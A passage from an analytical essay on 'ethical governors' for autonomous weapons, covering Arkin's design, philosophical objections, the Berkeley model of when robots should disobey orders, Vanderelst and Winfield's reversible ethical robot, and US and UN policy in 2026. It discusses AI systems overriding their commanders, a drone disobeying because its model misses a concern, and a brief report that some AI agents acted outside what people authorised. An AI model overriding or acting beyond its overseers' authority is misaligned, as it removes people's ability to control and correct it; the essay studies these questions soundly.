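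"Impossible" seems too strong, because armed forces also have an interest in avoiding accidents and crimes, and they often install devices that limit their own weapons, such as locks that prevent a single officer from launching a missile. But the clash is real whenever a refusal loses a battle, which is a reason not to leave the permanent rules to the officers who run the mission.

Matthias also objects that the metaphor treats morality as a feedback loop, in which a device measures how far behaviour has strayed from a correct value and pushes it back. This criticism fits the name better than the mechanism. Arkin's governor only blocks or permits attacks and does not measure any deviation. (The ethical adaptor does use feedback, but only to switch weapons off.)

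His remaining objections are that the idea confuses laws, rules of engagement and moral rules, and leaves out conscience and dissent. A governor cannot dissent as a soldier can, because it never rejects the rules people gave it. This defeats any claim that the machine is a moral agent, but not the modest claim that it can block some crimes.

In an interview with Reisener and Lehr (2012), *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*, Matthias considers the Kosovo rules of engagement that Arkin reproduces contradictory. One rule protects civilians and civilian objects from attack, while another makes an enemy aircraft a legitimate target when it flies over enemy territory. Matthias reads the second as covering any aircraft under the enemy's air traffic control, including airliners. Arkin's design would resolve this conflict by giving the prohibition priority, provided that the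 sensors recognised the airliner. But a programmer might define "enemy aircraft" by location alone and never include a test for passengers.

Matthias also asks who would check the code. The enemy's soldiers have an interest in how the machine will treat them, but the code would be secret, and the military that pays for it has an interest in rules that favour its own side. He wants independent outsiders to build such modules and the public to be able to inspect them. When interviewers asked whether a machine could do as well as soldiers if all these conditions were met, he conceded that it might then be possible to build one that acted morally better than a human. But he thinks the real world is so far from meeting the conditions that the question belongs to an "alternative universe".

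### Can anyone write moral judgement down?

The philosophers Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argued in 2015 that better technology cannot remove the main problem. *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), a blog post that examines their paper, reconstructs the argument in three steps:

1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement only if people can codify that judgement, meaning reduce it to a complete list of principles.
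2. Nobody can codify moral judgement.
3. Autonomous weapons therefore cannot exercise moral judgement.

The second step has support from philosophers such as John McDowell, who held that any set of moral rules, however subtle, will eventually produce a result that strikes us as wrong. Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that judgement depends on general principles at all. For example, a general could ban attacks on funerals like the soldiers' funeral in the cemetery test, but he might not think of a wedding, a ceasefire meeting or fighters carrying a wounded child to a doctor. Adding each new case to the list does not prove that the list is complete.

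*Should we stop killer robots?* replies that a machine might not need a written list, because it could learn from many examples, or engineers might one day copy the workings of a human brain in a computer. Learning avoids the first step of the argument but brings back the problem of calibration, because the machine may learn the wrong lesson from its examples and apply it confidently in a new place.

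Another reply is that a governor has a smaller task than a moral agent, because it only has to refuse in some situations, not work out what is right in all of them. A list of prohibitions that covers hospitals and prisoners is useful even if it is incomplete, just as a criminal code is useful although it doesn't describe a good life. But the governor also permits attacks, and people die when a gap in the list lets through an attack that should have been refused. An incomplete list is much safer in a machine that can only veto attacks that people have already judged than in one that may fire whenever no rule forbids it.

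MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, takes nearly the opposite view from Purves and his colleagues. He defends letting machines formulate, administer and enforce law, which by implication includes the laws of war, and argues that the values behind the rule of law require such automation. Machines could apply the same rule to two villages more consistently than two angry captains would, but that consistency is less desirable when the rule lacks an exception it needs.

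Purves and his colleagues distinguish moral mistakes from empirical ones, such as mistaking a farmer for a fighter, and practical ones, such as reacting too late. They accept that machines may make fewer empirical and practical mistakes. *Should we stop killer robots?* compares a hypothetical soldier with sound moral judgement, who selects the wrong target 20% of the time, with a hypothetical machine that has no moral judgement but does so 5% of the time. It would be hard to explain to the additional victims why the army should have sent the soldier.

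Purves, Jenkins and Strawser raise a second objection, which would apply even if the machine always chose correctly. They argue that someone who kills in war must act for the right reasons, and that a machine cannot act for moral reasons. They compare it to a sociopathic soldier who follows every rule but is unmoved by the value of the lives he takes. Most people would be uneasy about an army of such soldiers. They accept, however, that a large enough moral improvement could outweigh this objection.

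*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) replies that real soldiers do not always act for the right reasons either, since some kill out of hatred or revenge. A machine that cannot act for a wrong reason may therefore be preferable to soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for a right one. On this view, the objection counts against machines only when they are compared with an ideal army, and even then the lives that machines could save may matter more. The reply is persuasive about the machine's motives, but the people who send it still have their own, and a general who hates a village can use an emotionless drone to destroy it.

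### Better than human soldiers?

Arkin's standard for success is that robots obey the laws of war better than human soldiers do. This is a sensible starting point, because a machine that makes some mistakes may still save lives. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2015) describes his case as consequentialist, meaning it judges the weapons by their results, such as the number of lives lost. Sparrow also regards the standard as essentially consequentialist and finds it controversial for that reason. An army that knows its drones will kill a certain number of civilians by mistake may still be obliged to reduce that number, even if the drones do better than its worst soldiers.

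Even someone who accepts the standard needs evidence that a machine meets it. A fair test would require:

- the number of lawful and unlawful attacks by humans in comparable situations, not only the number of reported crimes
- the same figures for the machine, including its false refusals
- the information that each had at the time
- a comparison with the humans who would otherwise do the job, such as drone pilots in a safe control room, and with humans who use the governor only as an adviser

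The main evidence about human soldiers is still the 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq. *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* calls the survey's numbers of admitted and unreported war crimes "staggering" and argues that they make Arkin's claim far more plausible. But the survey does not give a rate of unlawful attacks, and it is not evidence about machines. Arkin's 2017 chapter for UNODA contains no measured comparison of soldiers and machines either.

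Collecting the figures would be difficult because unlawful attacks are hopefully rare. Suppose 1% of human pilots' attacks are unlawful, compared with 0.5% of a drone's. Researchers would need about 4,700 attacks by each to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. They shouldn't gather that data by using an untested machine in a war. They could simulate the attacks instead, but the results would apply only to situations that the simulator reproduced well.

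As a first step, researchers could give a recognition program and a governor the same images that Holbrook and colleagues showed to people, and compare both kinds of error. A good result would start to provide the evidence that Arkin's claim needs, though it would not prove that the machine was ready for battle.

### Enemies who learn the rules

These error rates hold only if the enemy does not adapt. An enemy hiding tanks beside a museum can learn exactly how close to it the drones will strike by sending cheap trucks closer and closer and noting which ones survive. In the earlier example, the governor refused 5% of lawful orders. If the enemy moved enough vehicles to raise this to 20%, only about 4% of the governor's refusals would be correct, even though its software had not changed. Operators would have even more reason to ignore the governor.

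Besides painting red crosses on ammunition stores, an enemy could fake a surrender, which is a war crime if he does it to kill or capture his opponents. Soldiers face these tricks too, and they sometimes react by ignoring real white flags. A governor would not become vengeful, but the same trick might keep working on it until somebody updated it. Arkin's adaptor switches off the drone's weapons after unexpected civilian deaths, so an enemy who could feed false casualty reports to its operators might disarm it.

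More accurate rules would remove some of these opportunities. For example, a governor that could recognise guns on a museum's roof would not always have to refuse an attack there, so the enemy would find it harder to use the museum as a hiding place. But this requires better perception, and a picture of a gun may then be enough to get a museum bombed. The enemy could use this to provoke an attack on civilians and blame his opponent.

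Secrecy offers limited help. Matthias wants the public to be able to inspect the code, but an enemy would read it too. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the rules, which mostly come from public treaties, and let independent inspectors examine the distances and thresholds in confidence. The enemy could still learn a good deal by watching what the drones refuse to attack, so the military would have to keep looking for signs of this.

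## Should a weapon be able to disobey its commander?

Governments promise to keep autonomous weapons under human control, and a weapon that can refuse orders takes some of that control away. This objection applies even to a governor that never makes a mistake. A commander has to answer for a battle, and it is hard to hold him fairly to account if a machine may refuse his orders. He also has to plan. If he sends six drones to cover a river crossing, he needs to know before his troops start across whether the governor will stop the drones from firing because there is a shrine on the far bank.

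"Human control" can mean the power to stop a weapon or the power to make it fire. Arkin's governor restricts only the power to make it fire, since the operator can use the negative override to stop the weapon at any time. People who fear killer robots mostly worry about machines that nobody can stop, so a governor preserves the kind of control that probably matters most to them.

People also keep control when the governor refuses an order, but it passes from the officer who gave the order to those who wrote the rules, who may be his superiors or the states that signed a treaty. Rules of engagement already restrict officers in this way. But an officer can break those rules in a situation their writers never imagined and explain himself afterwards, whereas a governor without a positive override holds him to them. The objection is therefore strongest for rules that fit some situations badly,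 such as keeping a fixed distance from a museum, and weakest for the ban on killing prisoners, because killing them is unlawful whatever happens on the battlefield.

### Is holding fire always the safe error?

One reply to the objection is that a mistaken refusal does little harm, since the weapon merely doesn't fire. Missile defence shows why this is sometimes false. Suppose a warship's radar detects something approaching fast. Let q be the probability that it is a missile, m the number of sailors the missile would kill, and n the number of people on board if it is an aircraft. Holding fire leads to fewer expected deaths only if

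qm < (1 − q)n

If an object is either a missile that would kill 20 sailors or an airliner carrying 150 people, the ship should hold fire unless it is at least 88% sure that the object is a missile. If the aircraft is instead a friendly fighter with a crew of two, like the Tornado that the Patriot battery shot down, the ship should fire once it is about 9% sure. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the ship's interceptors never miss. It still shows that a governor with a 90% threshold for both cases would often leave the sailors to die in the second.

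American policy already makes an exception for this kind of defence. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts weapons that defend crewed ships and occupied bases against sudden or massed attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and they target objects, not people.

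Civilians can also die because a robot holds fire. Suppose militiamen are shooting villagers outside a church, and an officer orders an armed drone overhead to attack the gunmen. A governor with the prototype's rule on cultural property would refuse because the gunmen are near the church, even though a small missile would not damage the building, and the villagers would be killed. Arkin's argument that a robot can wait before firing assumes that the robot is the one at risk, but in this case the villagers are.

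There are good reasons to be stricter about firing than about holding fire. Most people think it is worse to kill a civilian than to fail to save one, and the laws of war contain many prohibitions on attacking but few duties to attack. A refusal also usually leaves time for alternatives such as a second look or a different weapon, while nobody can undo a strike. But there is no time for alternatives when an incoming missile is ten seconds away, and few people think that avoiding one accidental death is worth letting a hundred villagers die. A governor for air defence or for protecting civilians therefore needs different thresholds from one for attacking convoys, and its designers have to count the people a refusal would leave unprotected.

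### When does a disobedient robot do better?

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) at the University of California, Berkeley, analyse the value of disobedience mathematically. They give the example of a self-driving car, which should let its owner take over when she thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

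In their model, a human gives an order at each step, and the robot then decides whether to follow it. Both want the same thing, but only the human knows exactly what that is. The value of an action a is

R(a) = θ₁φ₁(a) + θ₂φ₂(a) + …

where each φ is a feature of the action, such as its speed or the damage it causes, and each θ is the weight that the human gives to that feature. The robot can observe the features but has to infer the weights from the orders.

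The human sometimes gives the wrong order. The probability that he orders action a is proportional to exp(R(a)/β), where R(a) is the action's value, so he makes more mistakes when β is high and when the options are close in value. If β is 2 and two options differ in value by 2, he chooses the better one about 73% of the time.

Milli and colleagues then define two quantities. Obedience is the probability that the robot follows the order. The autonomy advantage, Δ, is how much better the robot does on average than if it had simply obeyed:

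Δ = E[R(robot's action) − R(ordered action)]

A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero, because it always takes the ordered action. To do better, it must sometimes disobey. Suppose the human with two options faces the same choice a hundred times. The robot sees about 73 orders for one option and 27 for the other, and infers that the 27 were mistakes. If it chooses the better option from then on, it gains 2 in the 27% of cases where the human makes a mistake, so its advantage Δ is about 0.54 per order. Its obedience falls to 73%, because it now follows only the correct orders.

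The researchers prove that this works in general, as long as the robot has the right model of the human. A robot that acts on its average estimate of the weights never does worse than an obedient one in expectation. It matches the obedient robot at every step only if the human never makes mistakes. In the long run, the robot gains more from disobeying a human who makes more mistakes, but it takes longer to learn what he wants because his orders are less informative.

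A wrong model of what the human cares about can reverse the result. In simulations with ten possible actions, robots whose model left out features the human cared about disobeyed more than they should have, and could end up worse off than a robot that followed every order. Robots whose model included extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than they would have been with the correct model, but still eventually reached the maximum advantage.

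Missing features in a robot's model cause disobedience because they make sensible orders look like mistakes. Suppose a drone's model covers only a target's military value and the number of people nearby. Its commander keeps ordering it to ignore an enemy gun on top of a dam, because breaching the dam would flood a town ten kilometres away. The model doesn't include flooding, so the drone classifies the gun as a valuable target with nobody nearby, treats the order as a mistake, and attacks.

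The researchers suggest a trial period to catch this. For its first few orders (ten in their simulation), the robot obeys while checking each order separately. It works out which weights would best explain the order, then checks whether it would have chosen the same action with those weights. A robot with a good model nearly always should. If the robot often would have chosen differently, its model is probably missing something, and it continues to obey. In the simulations, this check helped robots with missing features and did not harm the others. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but for now should err on the side of obedience.

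### Correcting a commander or resisting him

The robot in this model can replace an order with any action it prefers, including an attack nobody asked for. Arkin's governor has much less freedom. It can only replace an attack with something non-lethal, so it could never have bombed the dam against orders. Its advantage over blind obedience depends entirely on which orders it refuses. In the earlier example, it refused 9 unlawful orders and about 50 lawful ones in every thousand. It does better than an obedient weapon only if carrying out an unlawful order is more than 5.5 times as bad as refusing a lawful one (49.5 / 9). That condition is easy to meet for a strike on a parked truck, but it may not be met for air support to a surrounded platoon.

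More importantly, the Berkeley model assumes that the robot has the same goal as the human. A governor is partly meant for cases where their goals differ. If a captain wants shipwrecked sailors dead, a robot that accurately infers his wishes will serve him better than an obedient one, because it may shoot the sailors even when he gives the wrong coordinates by mistake. The mathematics therefore supports a machine that corrects a commander's mistakes. It doesn't support one that resists his crimes, which would need rules from someone other than the commander.

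The trial period would also be dangerous in a governor. If the machine's model conflicted with many of its commander's orders, the machine would treat the model as faulty and start obeying. That is reasonable when the commander is decent and the rules are bad. But the model would also conflict with many orders from a commander who kept ordering massacres, so the governor would start obeying him too.

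Other researchers want to make disobedience a design goal. Alexandra Coman and David Aha use the term "rebel agents" for AI agents that can oppose goals or plans people assign to them, for reasons that include ethics and safety. Reuth Mirsky argued in 2025 that machines that work in teams with people should be capable of "intelligent disobedience". The term comes from guide dogs, which refuse to lead their owners into traffic. A guide dog is a good model for correcting unintended mistakes, since the dog and its owner both want the owner to be safe. It also refuses in a small number of situations that trainers have practised with it. A targeting drone meets more varied situations, and the person its refusal protects is usually not the person giving the orders.

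In 2026, some AI agents acted outside what people had authorised. This gives commanders a reason to prefer a machine with a fixed list of refusals over one that decides for itself when to disobey.

### The ethical robot, reversed

Even if a machine refuses orders only for good reasons, its owner can change the software so that it refuses for bad ones. In Vanderelst and Winfield's experiment, a small change made a helpful robot point to the wrong button, and another version competed with the player. The three robots differed only in how they scored the outcomes they predicted.

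About once a second, the robot considered five actions. It could do nothing, walk to either button or point to either button. For each action it predicted where it and the player would end up. It then gave each of them a score between 0 and 1 that rose with their distance d from the wrong button:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Someone standing on the wrong button scores about 0.08, and someone a metre away scores almost 1. The robot carried out the action with the highest total, as long as the best and worst options differed enough. One line of code determined whose score counted:

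| Robot | Total score | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The player's score | Pointed to the correct button when the player headed for the wrong one |
| Competitive | Its own score | Walked to the correct button itself, whatever the player chose |
| Aggressive | Minus the player's score | Pointed to the wrong button when the player headed for the correct one |

Vanderelst and Winfield conclude from this that, to protect people, a robot has to know what they want and what will hurt them, and that the same knowledge makes it better at harming them.

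A governor could be just as easy to reverse. If someone changed the type of Arkin's hospital rule from "prohibition" to "obligation", a list of protected buildings would become a list of targets. The two-key lock on the permanent rules offers some protection against a rogue officer, but it wouldn't stop a government that wanted to bomb hospitals, because the government would hold both keys.

Still, such a government gains little from reversing the governor, because it could delete the component and order the strikes, and hospitals are usually easy to find without it. The experiment is more worrying for designs that predict how people will move, such as Winfield's own consequence engine. In a weapon, that software could delay firing until a bus had left the street, but reversing one sign in its code could make it delay until the street was full.

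Governors are therefore useful mainly in an armed force whose leaders want to obey the law and whose subordinates sometimes don't. Vanderelst and Winfield consider making each robot verify its rules with a secure server, and shutting it down if the check fails, to stop owners from changing the rules. They doubt this would deter a determined designer or hacker, and conclude that preventing misuse requires legislation, not engineering. The server would also cause problems on a battlefield, because a drone that lost its radio link could not complete the check, and whoever ran the server could shut down an army's robots.

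### Is the governor a smokescreen?

William Fleischman argued in 2015 that research on ethical governors is itself immoral, because it is a smokescreen that makes the development of lethal robots look legitimate. He thought engineers and scientists should refuse to work on such weapons. His objection applies whether or not governors work, because even a prototype that has only held its fire on mourners in a simulation can make a politician more comfortable buying armed robots, and the robots he buys may not include a governor.

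In 2013 Arkin supported a moratorium on deploying such weapons until they meet international standards, though he thought an outright ban was premature. He also sees a duty to look for technology that reduces the killing of civilians. His support for a moratorium is hard to reconcile with the charge that he is trying to rush weapons into service. But the moratorium assumes that the machines may one day meet the standards, so it allows research to continue, and Fleischman wants to stop that research.

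Events since then support neither man very well. Autonomous drones have reportedly killed people in Ukraine, and the accounts of those attacks mention no governor, so the makers apparently didn't need one as a smokescreen. Governments instead offer the reassurance that a human stays in charge. When asked about its new targeting doctrine in 2026, the Pentagon replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. That phrase is more likely than Arkin's prototype to make these weapons sound safer than they are. Fleischman's warning would become more pressing if a manufacturer began to advertise a governor without publishing its error rates.

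### American policy

The department issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023. The revised version requires designers to make sure the people in charge of a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to what it attacks. The policy section does not define "appropriate". Operators must have an interface that shows what they need to do and what the system will do, with clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The department must also be able to disengage or deactivate AI systems that behave in unintended ways.

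One clause comes close to requiring machine refusal. A weapon must complete its attack within a time, an area and other limits that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must end the attack or ask the operator for further input. A drone whose target drives out of the permitted area would therefore have to break off or ask. But this kind of refusal still serves the commander's intentions, because the weapon stops when it can't carry them out. If the commander intends to bomb a clinic inside the permitted area, the clause doesn't require the weapon to stop.

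The duty to follow the laws of war falls on the people who authorise, direct or operate the weapon, so the Department of Defense neither requires nor forbids a governor in its policy section. A governor with readable rules would help meet the demand for technology that the relevant personnel can audit and explain. But adding one to a weapon already in service could require new senior approval if the change to its algorithms took the weapon outside what officials had approved.

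In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. This is the directive's first fixed revision schedule, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The update was still pending in late July, when Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) argued that the definitions needed an update and pointed out that people could not agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

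The update is meant to ensure that the military adopts AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". This does not clearly ban disobedient machines, because the memorandum defines the chain of command as the succession of people who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". Shooting prisoners is not a lawful objective, so a machine that refused to do it would arguably be respecting the chain of command. A machine that refused a lawful order by mistake would not be, and the definition doesn't specify who decides whether a refusal was mistaken.

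The memorandum also requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action, and steerable, meaning that people can shape their internal behaviour to pursue given objectives. A rule-based governor suits both requirements better than a language model's trained tendency to refuse, because an officer can find the rule that caused a refusal and have it changed. However, this also makes the rule against bombing hospitals easier to find and change.

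A refusal that a manufacturer controls is in a much weaker position. Agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, or disable or degrade it. They must also prevent material changes "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". It is unclear whether the quoted condition applies to the whole list or only to changes. If it applies to the whole list, a manufacturer could build in a ban on attacking hospitals as long as the government knew and agreed. If it applies only to changes, even an agreed ban might not be allowed, provided that a fixed rule counts as a company's capability to prevent use. Under either reading, a company could hardly run the secure server that Vanderelst and Winfield considered.

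Suppliers have a further reason to avoid refusals. Under the memorandum, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with waivers of up to a year. CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes this as largely a response to the dispute with Anthropic. A drone maker that wanted its product to refuse unlawful orders would be wise to let the military write the rules, even though they are meant to restrain the military.

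The role of human judgement may be shrinking. Officials revised American targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing the change, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The doctrine says that humans currently initiate actions, but it foresees systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and adds that future wars may require completely autonomous ones. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them. The Pentagon says that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

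If the doctrine's prediction comes true, the case for a governor becomes stronger. A human who initiates each attack can decline to, but one who only monitors the machine has to notice an unlawful attack in time to stop it, and people are not very good at that. A governor would then be the only check that had to approve an attack before it happened. It would also interfere less with human control than it does today, since most of the decisions it blocked would be the machine's own.

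### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible set of rules. They did not settle whether the rules would be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

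The conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November without a decision to negotiate a treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* explains that the conference chose the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate".

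Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* notes. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and insisted that a binding treaty was still possible. The mandate contains no rule for weapons, so for now it neither permits nor forbids machines to refuse orders.

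The ICRC regretted the outcome. It wants a binding treaty that bans autonomous weapons that directly target people or have unpredictable effects, and restricts the rest. It noted that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

A governor would not exempt a weapon from the second of these bans, because a drone that hunts infantry but refuses to shoot the wounded still targets people. Governors might matter more for the ban on unpredictable weapons. If a fixed rule reliably keeps a drone away from hospitals, its operator can better predict where it will strike. He may not be able to predict when it will refuse, but an unexpected refusal is mostly a problem for his own side, and the ICRC's main concern is protecting civilians. A governor that learned its rules from data could make attacks harder to predict, which would strengthen the case for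 banning the weapon.

Governors would be most clearly useful in the weapons that the ICRC wants to restrict but not ban, such as those that attack only vehicles or missiles. A treaty could require such a weapon to refuse targets outside a permitted class, area or period. States might accept this requirement more readily than a machine that judges its commander's orders, because it resembles the limits Directive 3000.09 already sets. But the requirement would not stop a weapon from carrying out an unlawful order that stayed within the treaty's limits.

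Existing law may come closer to requiring refusal than any of these proposals do. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the civilian harm would be excessive. This duty falls on people, but if a state launches a drone that nobody can contact afterward, no one can cancel the attack when a school bus stops beside the target. A state that wants to use such a drone near civilians therefore has a good legal reason to enable it to call off its own attack. Otherwise, the state should maintain a working link between the drone and someone who can.
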